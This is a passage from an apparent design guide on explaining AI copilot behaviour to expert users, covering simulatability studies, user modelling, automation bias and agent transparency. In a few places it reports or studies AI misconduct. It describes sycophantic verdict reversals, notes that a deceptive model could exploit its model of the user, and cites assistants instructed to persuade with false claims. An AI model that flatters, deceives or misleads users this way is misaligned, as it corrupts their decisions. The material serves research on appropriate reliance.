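A designer can learn more by comparing what users say with what they do. A user may say she opens the register entry for every foreign supplier, while the software's log shows she opened three of the last 30. The log alone could also mislead, since she may have recognised the other 27 suppliers and not needed to look them up. The designer can settle this by asking her about particular invoices in the log.

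### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Asking users to predict the copilot's answers can also test whether an explanation has taught them anything. Counterfactual simulatability is how well someone who has seen a model's answer and explanation can predict its answer to a changed version of the question. If a programmer learns from an explanation that the names "max" and "min" led the copilot to a wrong answer, she should be able to predict that using different names will change its answer.

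Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tried this with 28 volunteers. Participants saw a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. The researchers used 50 original questions and changed each in seven ways, so "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?"

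With explanations, participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The accuracy gain is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which chance could easily produce. The rise in confidence is much larger, though some of it may come from seeing the question a second time.

The results also depended on how the researchers changed the question. The explanation helped most when they added background facts, raising participants' accuracy from 76% to 82%. When they reversed an assumption in the original question, participants were right only 36% of the time without the explanation and 40% with it, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

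Participants also wrote down their reasons, much as they might have thought aloud. They did best when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. Explanations helped less when they didn't cover the condition that had changed. Some explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. One compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean the model would call police work dangerous.

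Hong and Roth ran the same test with language models instead of the volunteers. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. Part of the gain may come from the models guessing more often, since they could decline to make a prediction. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so designers can't assume that an explanation that helps a model will help their users.

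This matters because much of the other evidence comes from models predicting models. The largest such study is by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They measure how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, most of them about people described by a short list of facts, such as patients who might have heart disease. The two questions in each pair differed in at most two facts. Explanations raised the accuracy of the observers, five other models, by 11% to 36.5% of the possible improvement. A rise from 80% to 84%, for example, is 4 points out of a possible 20, or 20%. But 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In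 one case GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men, explaining that it would not take active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men with the four women in the other lane.

So the explanations contain information about how a model will behave, but the 28 volunteers learned little from theirs. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and questions.

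An explanation can improve someone's predictions of a copilot's answers without teaching them much about the copilot. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a judge model predicted other models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. Seeing Llama-3-8B's step-by-step reasoning improved the judge's predictions of that model's answers by 24 percentage points. The same reasoning improved its predictions of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Roughly three quarters of the benefit therefore seems to have come from information about the passage, which would help predict any model's answers. A bookkeeper who predicts the copilot better after an explanation may likewise have learned more about the invoice than about the copilot. To check, a designer can test her predictions on invoices that she can already classify and that the copilot gets wrong.

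He should also avoid questions that depend on facts the explanation doesn't cover. Mayne and colleagues give an example from earlier work, in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. An observer then has to predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. She can understand the explanation perfectly and still not know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

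Finally, the copilot's answer has to be stable enough to predict. Karvonen and colleagues ran each version of a prompt 30 times. They counted a change as having an effect if it shifted the frequency of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the shift was 15 points or less. They also filtered out behaviour that varied for no apparent reason, such as the name of a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit. A designer who runs each question only once might mark a user wrong for failing to predict random variation.

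### The copilot's picture of its user

Designers can do this testing before release, but people they never tested will also use the copilot. It can adapt to them only if it has its own model of what each user knows.

In the 1980s, before today's language models, Cécile Paris built TAILOR, a program that adapted its descriptions of devices such as telephones to what the user knew. She had compared encyclopedias for adults and children and found that the adult entries tended to list an object's parts, while the children's entries explained step by step how it worked. TAILOR therefore described parts to experts and processes to novices. It also recorded which objects and basic concepts a user knew, so it could switch to explaining the process when it reached a part the user didn't know. This doesn't establish whether such tailoring improves decisions.

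A language model can pick up this information from conversation. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose using that ability to help people understand the model itself. Agentic interpretability, as they define it, has three components:

- Proactive assistance: the model offers clarifications and suggests things to explore without waiting for a question.
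- Multi-turn interaction: the user's understanding builds up over a conversation, with room to go back and correct it.
- A mutual mental model: the model keeps track of what the user knows and gets wrong, while she develops a better picture of the model.

The model can represent the user's understanding implicitly, for instance by retaining her earlier statement that she knew nothing about gravitational waves. It can also keep an explicit, organised record of what she has said she understands and what confuses her.

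Kim and colleagues argue that finding out what the user understands improves on one-off explanations, because a model without information about its user has to guess what she needs. It may get this right only by luck or by saying far too much. If a bookkeeper's first few questions showed that she knew the tax rules, a copilot could skip them, tell her about its trouble with foreign invoices, and ask her to predict how it would handle a few. Any wrong predictions would show what to explain next. Kim and colleagues imagine a chess program that teaches a new concept in this way, with puzzles and quizzes. Their examples are hypothetical, and they report no experiment showing that the approach works.

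They concede several limits. A conversation follows the user's interests and may never reach an important fault, so they consider direct inspection of a model's internals better suited to high-stakes safety work. The user's replies also shape the explanation, so two people who start with the same question can get different explanations, which makes controlled comparison and replication difficult. They suggest using language models in place of users during development. That is risky without regular checks with real people, given how poorly the judge model matched the volunteers in Hong and Roth's study. The approach also depends on a cooperative model, since a deceptive one could use what it has inferred about the user to mislead her.

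Even a cooperative model may have little to teach users about itself. Kim and colleagues accept that models often can't accurately explain their own behavior, and the evidence on how well they can do so is mixed. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped observers predict its behavior better than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how they would respond to changed prompts. A different model trained on the same data predicted each model's responses just as well, which suggests that neither had special access to information about itself.

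### How user models go wrong

A copilot that lacks information about its user may invent some. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain film recommendations, using 18 prompts that varied in the information they contained. When a prompt included no information about the user's tastes, the model made up which films the user had watched or which genres they liked. Two other models did the same.

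When 216 participants rated explanations from five of the prompts, the highest average score, 3.63 out of 5, went to a prompt that asked for transparency and described the user only as a layperson. That prompt didn't include what the user had watched or how the system had chosen the film, so the model could only guess at the reasons it gave. A prompt that supplied just the actual link between user and film scored lowest, at 3.12. However, the participants saw films from other people's viewing records, and a real customer might well notice if an explanation cited a film she had never seen. A professional user may find invented details harder to spot. For example, a bookkeeper with hundreds of suppliers may simply believe a copilot that writes "as you usually do with this supplier".

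Including information about the user in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Wardatzky and colleagues found that when the prompt contained both the user's viewing history and details of the recommendation system, the model systematically ignored the history. A designer should check that changing the user's record changes the explanation.

A copilot's user model can also be wrong because people overestimate how well they understand things, which is called the illusion of explanatory depth. If the copilot notes that the bookkeeper "understands foreign invoices" because she said so, it may leave out an explanation she needs. It would do better to rely on what she can predict.

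Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is a danger when the copilot has information about its user's opinions as well as her knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They collected cases in which a model reversed its verdict after the user added an opinion such as "I'm pretty sure the poster is not the asshole". A copilot that did the same with invoices would agree with the bookkeeper even when she had chosen the wrong category. The copilot should adapt its explanation to what she knows, but it shouldn't change its answer just because of her opinion. Designers can test whether it does by removing her opinion from the prompt and checking whether the proposed category changes.

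A good user model is also a privacy risk, because it records what a professional doesn't understand. Her employer might want to use it in her next appraisal. If she suspects that her employer can read it, she may stop asking basic questions, and the copilot will overestimate what she knows. In the EU, such a record is personal data under the GDPR, so she can ask to see it and have errors corrected. Designers can reduce the risk by storing only what the explanations need, deleting it when it's no longer useful, and keeping it out of reports to her employer.

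## Recognising misplaced trust in expert users

Experiments with pilots and doctors show that experienced people sometimes follow advice they had the means to reject, and reject advice that would have helped them. The experiments also give some support to the view that designers can worry less about experts than about trainees, because experts are right more often and should find it easier to spot a wrong answer.

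### Pilots and the false fire warning

In the 1990s, airlines were moving to cockpits where computers detected faults and told the crew what to do. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied how professional pilots used these aids. They looked for two kinds of error. A pilot makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the automation didn't report it. She makes a commission error when she follows a wrong warning or instruction without checking her other instruments, or despite what they show.

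Pilots made commission errors even when they knew what to check. Although researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of an engine fire, virtually all of them shut the engine down after a false fire warning, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

When pilots described their decisions afterwards, they tended to remember seeing signs that they would have expected but that had never appeared. So when a designer asks experts how they checked an AI copilot's advice, the experts may sincerely describe a check they never made.

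Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on their errors. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Perhaps careful people simply feel more accountable. If so, reminding users under every answer that they are responsible won't help much.

### How far experience protects doctors

In the best-known medical experiment, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. They made the first ten correct to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental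 estimate of automation bias.

A smaller experiment found a similar result for novices but a different one for the most experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans. They read each scan once with AI and once without, and on some scans the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

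| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right advice | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong advice | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | The same scans, with a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments. The very experienced mammogram readers still got more than half of the images wrong when the advice was wrong, while false findings on brain scans had no effect on the very experienced readers. The brain scan result rests on only 30 readings, so it may not hold up. The mammogram figures compare images with correct advice to images with wrong advice, so part of the gap may come from correct advice raising scores. A real product that was wrong on 12 cases in 40 would also probably lose its users' confidence fairly soon.

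Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a working AI instead of invented advice. They had 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate, the cells it had detected and some example images on the screen. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for one kind of DNA test.

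The AI helped overall, reducing the experts' average error without time pressure from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But in 67 of the 560 assessments, an expert's estimate crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the AI, and in 38 of those the expert had been right and the AI was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 to report an automation bias rate of about 7%. This error can only happen when the expert starts out right and the AI is wrong, so the rate among those cases must have been higher. However, the AI may not have caused all 38 errors, because some experts would have changed their estimates after two weeks anyway, and no group repeated the task without AI to measure this.

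The experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. There were 19 of these errors with the countdown and 19 without it, but the countdown seems to have made them larger. The final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

The experts also showed anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. On average they moved about 48% of the way from their first estimate to the AI's, and 54% under time pressure. So an expert who first said 20% and then saw the AI's 40% would finish near 30%, crossing the 25% line. Moving halfway towards a second opinion is often sensible, because averaging two independent estimates tends to cancel errors, but the experts also moved towards the AI's poor estimates, though less strongly. More experienced experts moved less.

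### When experts reject good advice

A user who is more accurate than the copilot should usually keep her own answer when they disagree. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the copilot is right 80% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the user's. An expert who is right 90% of the time will disagree with it in 26 cases out of 100, and she will be right in 18 of them. A trainee who is right 70% of the time will disagree in 38 cases, and the copilot will be right in 24 of them. So without further information, the trainee should switch to the copilot's answer and the expert should keep her own, although she will then reject a correct answer in eight cases.

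Expert clinicians seem more reluctant than non-experts to rely on AI. Of the 45 studies in the scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, five measured attitudes, and four of those found that experts trusted AI less than non-experts did or thought it less helpful. Five of ten studies found that experts followed its recommendations less often, and the other five found no clear relationship. Two studies found that experts were better at resisting wrong advice. This reluctance also means they gain less when the AI is right and contradicts them. AI improved the performance of both groups about equally in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six and experts more in two.

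On this evidence, senior clinicians' trust is reasonably calibrated as a group, since the people with least to gain from AI trust it least. Resolution, meaning how closely trust follows differences in the AI's reliability, is worse. The review found that clinicians often couldn't reliably tell which recommendations to accept and which to reject. An expert who is sceptical of everything is protected from wrong advice but also loses the benefit of correct advice.

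That problem has occurred in practice. The review cites two hospital deployments where clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement, and patient outcomes did not change. It also describes a trial in which doctors with a chatbot diagnosed no better than doctors without one, although the chatbot alone did better than the doctors. The pathologists also seemed reluctant to accept AI estimates that contradicted their own, whether or not the AI was right.

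### Misjudging how much the copilot helps

Experts can also be wrong about whether a copilot is useful to them. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly allowed or disallowed AI tools for each of 246 tasks. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

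The slowdown result is now out of date. METR began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

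The programmers' misjudgement in the first trial still matters to designers because they knew their code extremely well and had just done the work, yet were wrong about the direction of the effect. Experts can also trust copilots too little as the tools improve. A programmer who gave up on AI in early 2025, for good reasons, may be rejecting a much better tool today.

### Attention, checking and unfamiliar cases

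Misplaced trust arises partly because people stop checking for themselves once an aid is checking for them. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students did simplified flying tasks. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do, but it did not announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18.

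The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though the researchers had told them that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. Only one student resisted all six. The students also underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 events compared with 83.7 without it, so taking it away would have prevented the new errors but brought back a larger number of old ones.

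Checking also takes time, and experts rarely have much of it. An expert can often check faster than a novice, but a reliable copilot makes few errors for her to find, and a specialist may have 80 scans to read before lunch. Skipping most checks may then be reasonable. It becomes a problem when she skips them just as often on the cases where the copilot is weak.

Expertise is also narrower than a job title suggests. A tax lawyer who asks a copilot about employment law may feel nearly as confident as usual but be much less able to spot a mistake. The same goes for a breast radiologist who reads a brain scan.

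In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) invented a disease and a drug so that both would be unfamiliar to physicians. In their first experiment, 105 physicians each saw 60 imaginary patients. An AI had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because, in both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

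The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive but only 56% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating was 50 for both.

Following the AI's labels produced misleading evidence that they were correct. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, only because more of them got the drug. A physician who counted recoveries would think the AI had been right. To discover the mistake, she would have to compare recovery rates among the treated patients in each group.

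In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug did nothing and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the rest, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 for the two groups, when the correct rating was zero. They had evidence that patients recovered without the drug, since a typical physician left about 19 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover.

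Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have been sensible to defer to the AI, since they knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them whether the AI was validated. That could excuse their treatment decisions, but it's a weaker excuse for rating a useless drug as fairly effective after watching 60 patients. The problem may not be specific to AI, because the same researchers had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public without presenting the labels as an AI's work.

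### What feedback teaches

The physicians saw what happened to each patient, but they had to work out for themselves whether the label had been right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested much plainer feedback in the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. The participants were students and online recruits, so the results don't transfer directly to experts.

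Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, hard enough that students got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer, an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer, and a mixed one did each half the time. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, which measured how much influence it had by then.

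In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after every conversation. In the last conversation, the helpful assistant persuaded 95% of its participants, the mixed one 80% and the unhelpful one 61%. In the second experiment, participants got no feedback, and the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%, even though the unhelpful assistant had already given four wrong answers in a row. Participants had some inkling of this, because they rated the unhelpful assistant as wrong more often than the helpful one, but they still followed it.

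The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or no feedback. This time the last question was one that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often it persuaded students in conversation.

| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
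| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Students who got feedback clearly learned which assistant to trust, while the difference between the two assistants without feedback was small enough to be chance. But in the top row, every student who was persuaded gave up a correct answer. Students who knew that their assistant had a perfect record did this 67% of the time, compared with 38% for those who had the same assistant and no feedback. Feedback taught them how good the assistant was in general, but it also made them more likely to accept its next mistake. The radiologists whose first ten suggestions were all correct were in much the same position, as are professionals with a good copilot. These professionals also need help noticing when the copilot might get a particular case wrong.

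In the fourth experiment, online participants got feedback and advice from either GPT-5 or another person. They ended up with the adviser's answer in 83% of conversations with GPT-5 and 65% of those with a person. A perfect record also helped GPT-5 more than it helped human advisers. In the final conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one, compared with 51% and 45% for human advisers.

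These results are also relevant to explanations written in prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, a conversation with the assistant persuaded 42% of students, while the answer alone persuaded 17%. Unlike ordinary copilots, their models were instructed to persuade, using false claims if necessary. Experts should also be harder to persuade in their own field, since participants who were more confident at the start changed their minds less.

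Professionals seldom get feedback as clear as this. None of the 45 studies in the scoping review gave clinicians feedback on their performance, and only one followed their decisions over time. Feedback can also be uneven. A radiologist who accepts a copilot's warning and orders a biopsy soon learns whether the warning was right, but if she accepts its finding that a scan is clear, she may not learn whether that was right for years. A copilot could provide some of the missing feedback by showing her the outcomes of past cases once they are known, grouped by type and by whether she had followed or overruled it.

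### Loss of skill

If experts lose skill while using a copilot, they also lose the ability to check it. The most often cited evidence of such skill loss is a 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues. It covered four colonoscopy centres in Poland and 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies the doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI that marks possible polyps. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after.

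That is a large drop for three months, and it may have other causes. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out in reply that the number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled after the AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors may have found less. The doctors' results with AI add to this doubt, because they found adenomas in only 25.3% of those colonoscopies, a lower rate than before the AI arrived. Either they had lost so much skill that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else about the patients or the workload had changed.

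If the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen, as Skitka's students apparently waited for the aid, rather than forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. The habit of looking for themselves might come back faster than a lost skill, but the study can't distinguish the two explanations. Designers can at least measure how well experts work alone before they get a copilot, because nobody can detect a later decline in skill without that baseline.

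### Signs a designer can observe

Designers can learn more about misplaced trust from what experts do than from asking how much they trust the copilot, which reveals little. The students in Skitka's study underrated their aid but still followed its wrong instructions, and the physicians' ratings of the AI's reliability didn't predict how they treated patients. Most signs in experts' behaviour also have an explanation other than misplaced trust, which the designer has to rule out.

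| What the designer sees | What may be wrong | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts proposals as quickly on hard cases as on easy ones | She has stopped checking | She already knew the answer |
| She reports only the problems the copilot flagged | She has stopped looking for others | There were no others |
| She overrules right and wrong proposals equally often | She can't tell them apart | There are too few cases to judge |
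| She still rejects a kind of proposal after an update fixed it | Her mental model is out of date | The fault persists in the cases she handles |
| Her results without the copilot get worse | She is losing skill or waiting for prompts | Her cases are harder or her workload is heavier |

Misplaced trust can also affect a decision the designer isn't monitoring. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists rated breast images on BI-RADS and recommended what to do next, sometimes while shown a wrong risk estimate. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right category despite the wrong estimate, they changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. Software that logged only the category would have recorded those cases as successes.

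Seeing an AI's output sometimes changes an expert's confidence but not her answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees explained why they had revised their assessments after seeing an AI's output. They gave a mixture of reasons for changing a rating, including that the AI had pointed out something they had missed, but when they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own judgement. The pathology experts also became more confident with AI, and relied on it more in the cases where they felt most confident. If an expert becomes more confident in her answer without looking at new evidence, the designer should find out why.

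## Choosing what the explanation says

The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning could have checked five other indicators. An explanation that showed the most informative of these beside the warning might have stopped the shutdown. Choosing the right content is harder for a copilot built on a language model, because it can add reasons, links, past cases and pages of working to any answer, whether or not the answer is correct.

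### How people explain things to each other

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller thought that explainable AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuition about what makes an explanation good, and that the people who understand a model best are poor judges of what helps a lay user. He draws four findings, and each suggests a design choice for the boiler invoice, which the copilot proposed categorizing as business.

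People ask why one thing happened instead of another, and often leave the alternative unsaid. Miller calls this alternative the foil. A bookkeeper who asks why the copilot chose the business category probably means "why not the household one?" If the copilot's explanation is "installation work at a business address", only the address answers her question, because installation work can fall into either category. If she had expected a category for goods, she would need the word "installation" instead. The copilot can guess the foil, perhaps by taking the category it ranked second, or it can let her click on any category and ask why the copilot didn't choose it.

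People rarely expect an explanation to include every cause of an event. When explaining, they pick one or two causes, and cognitive biases influence the choice. The copilot's proposal may depend on the supplier, the wording, the amount and the address. To help the bookkeeper check it, the designer should pick the fact that would change the proposal if it were false, which here is the address. Selecting facts can also hide a problem, since the company-register entry may be accurate and still lead to the wrong category if the boiler heats the flat upstairs. To help users catch errors, the designer should also show the strongest fact against the proposal, if the copilot has one.

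Miller's third finding, that "probabilities probably don't matter", means that people find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying as an explanation unless it comes with a cause. "Most of this supplier's customers are businesses" doesn't explain why this customer counts as one. But the bookkeeper may still want to see the copilot's record on similar invoices when deciding whether to check. The designer can give the reason in the explanation and show that record separately.

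Finally, explanations are social. People fit them to what they think the listener already believes, usually in conversation. The copilot should therefore leave out what the bookkeeper already knows, including anything it told her a few minutes earlier.

Miller illustrates these points with an imaginary program that identifies spiders, beetles and other arthropods in photographs. A user asks why it labelled one image a spider instead of a beetle, and it answers that the animal has eight legs while beetles have six. The user asks how it determined the number of legs, and it highlights the ones it counted. The user then asks why it didn't choose "octopus", since an octopus can also have eight legs, and it replies that it only classifies arthropods.

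The highlighted legs are the most useful part for checking, because anyone can count them. The octopus answer reveals a different weakness, since a program with no category for octopuses might well call one a spider and give the same convincing reason about legs. An explanation can meet all of Miller's criteria and still support a wrong answer, so a designer also needs evidence of how people act on the explanation.

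### What operators need to see

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed three levels of information for people who supervise machines. The levels build on a theory of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. They can be applied to the copilot that stops halfway through a batch of invoices on the day of a filing deadline.

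| Level | What the operator learns | What the bookkeeper might see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Current state | The agent's goal, status and proposed action | 62 of 100 invoices posted, paused at number 63 |
| 2. Reasoning | Why it is acting this way, and what limits it | Number 63 lacks the supplier's tax number |
| 3. Projected outcome | What will probably happen, and how uncertain that is | Nine more invoices have the same gap, so the return may miss the 5 pm deadline |

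Chen and colleagues allow an explanation to omit some of the three levels. An operator with only seconds to act may do best with the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasoning.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known test of the model. Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second as an alternative. The lowest level of transparency showed participants the basic plan. The middle level added the agent's reasoning about factors such as speed and coverage, and the highest added what the agent was uncertain about, such as how fog would affect speed. Each participant completed eight missions at each level, and the agent's recommendation was wrong in three of the eight.

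Performance improved with transparency, while workload and response time did not increase. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports that showing the agent's reasoning raised acceptance of its correct advice by 11%, to 87%, and that also showing its uncertainty raised acceptance only to 89%. Trust rose too, but the agent was equally unreliable at every level of transparency, so the higher trust isn't a benefit in itself.

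The agent made errors because its calculations left out information such as the commander's intentions or new intelligence. This favours showing reasons, because an operator who has that information can notice that it is missing from the agent's list of factors. A bookkeeper who knows about the flat upstairs is in the same position. Reasons would probably help her less if the copilot's mistake concerned something she didn't know either.

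Bhaskara counts two studies in which extra information worsened performance. In one, an agent recommended changing a convoy's route because of dense fog, and one version also stated that the fog report was an hour old. The added detail didn't increase the share of correct decisions. The researchers thought it created ambiguity, presumably because operators had to work out whether hour-old fog still mattered. If the copilot can work out what a fact means for the decision, the designer should show that conclusion with the fact.

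*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a later review of 17 experiments, found little sign that transparency overloads people. Only two studies showed an increase in workload. In one, people looked at the display for longer, and in the other they had more text to read. Transparency showed promise when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised its work. But 12 of the studies tested people who weren't experts in the task, often students, and two of the four "expert" studies tested ordinary car drivers.

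The review's most useful evidence for professionals comes from three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed operators in nuclear control rooms. When the automation reported only which equipment had failed, the operators' situation awareness did not improve. When it also reported why, they rated their awareness higher, though van de Merwe and colleagues warn that such ratings may instead measure how confident people are in their awareness. In the third experiment, an agent ran the whole plant, and extra displays showed its activities. Operators then noticed fewer deviations in the process and verified less information, perhaps because the extra displays drew their attention away from the plant. The review recommends considering whether to add such information to the displays people already use.

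More recent experiments suggest that a good display can even reduce workload. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose vehicles for 200 missions with advice that was right 75% of the time. In half of the missions, the display showed how the software had reached its recommendation, which environmental factors it had considered and how they would affect each plan. With this information, students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, correct decisions were about a quarter faster with the more transparent of two displays, and trust didn't change.

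The extra speed makes sense if the display did arithmetic that participants would otherwise have done themselves. That makes the advice easier to check, but people don't always check it. Tatasciore and colleagues acknowledge that in two of their earlier experiments transparency also made people more likely to agree with the advice, and that most of the benefit came from accepting correct advice. In an experiment by a different research group, transparency made people worse at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

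### The kinds of content a language model can offer

In these vehicle experiments, designers decided in advance which factors the display would list. The designer of a language-model copilot can choose from many more kinds of content.

| Content | What it might be for the boiler invoice | What the bookkeeper must do to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | A firm is registered at the address, so the business category applies | Confirm the fact and know the tax rule |
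| Similar cases | Earlier boiler invoices with their final categories | Judge whether they match in the ways that matter |
| Sources | Links to the register entry and the tax rule | Open and read them |
| Reasoning trace | The model's full working, including false starts | Follow pages of text |
| Summary of the trace | The same working in a paragraph | Follow it without the omitted steps |
| Arguments on both sides | The register entry for, the possible flat upstairs against | Find out which argument applies |

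Showing users similar cases looks promising because professionals often reason from precedent. Casolin and colleagues tested this approach on bird identification and found that no style of explanation improved on plain advice. Participants named the species in a photograph, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI was right on seven of the 12 birds. Some participants also saw the two most similar photographs from the AI's training data, some saw the parts of the image that had influenced the AI most, and some saw both.

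| Explanation | Switched to the AI when wrong at first and the AI was right | Kept their answer when right at first and the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Highlighted features | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Similar cases | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

The groups that saw similar birds followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. But Casolin and colleagues left species names off the photographs so that both styles of explanation would carry the same information, which meant participants couldn't see whether the similar birds belonged to the species the AI had named. A bookkeeper who is shown earlier invoices with their final categories could compare those categories with the current proposal, and a similar boiler that she had filed under "household" would be a useful warning. The bird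 experiment therefore gives a reason to avoid unlabelled examples, but provides little evidence about labelled ones.

### Reasons and sources

The largest of these experiments on language-model explanations is by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 initial tasks, and participants ended up agreeing with nine of those wrong answers. People who avoided its errors had often checked sources. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. One participant accepted ChatGPT's answer, then checked the sources and noticed that ChatGPT had assumed the wrong board size.

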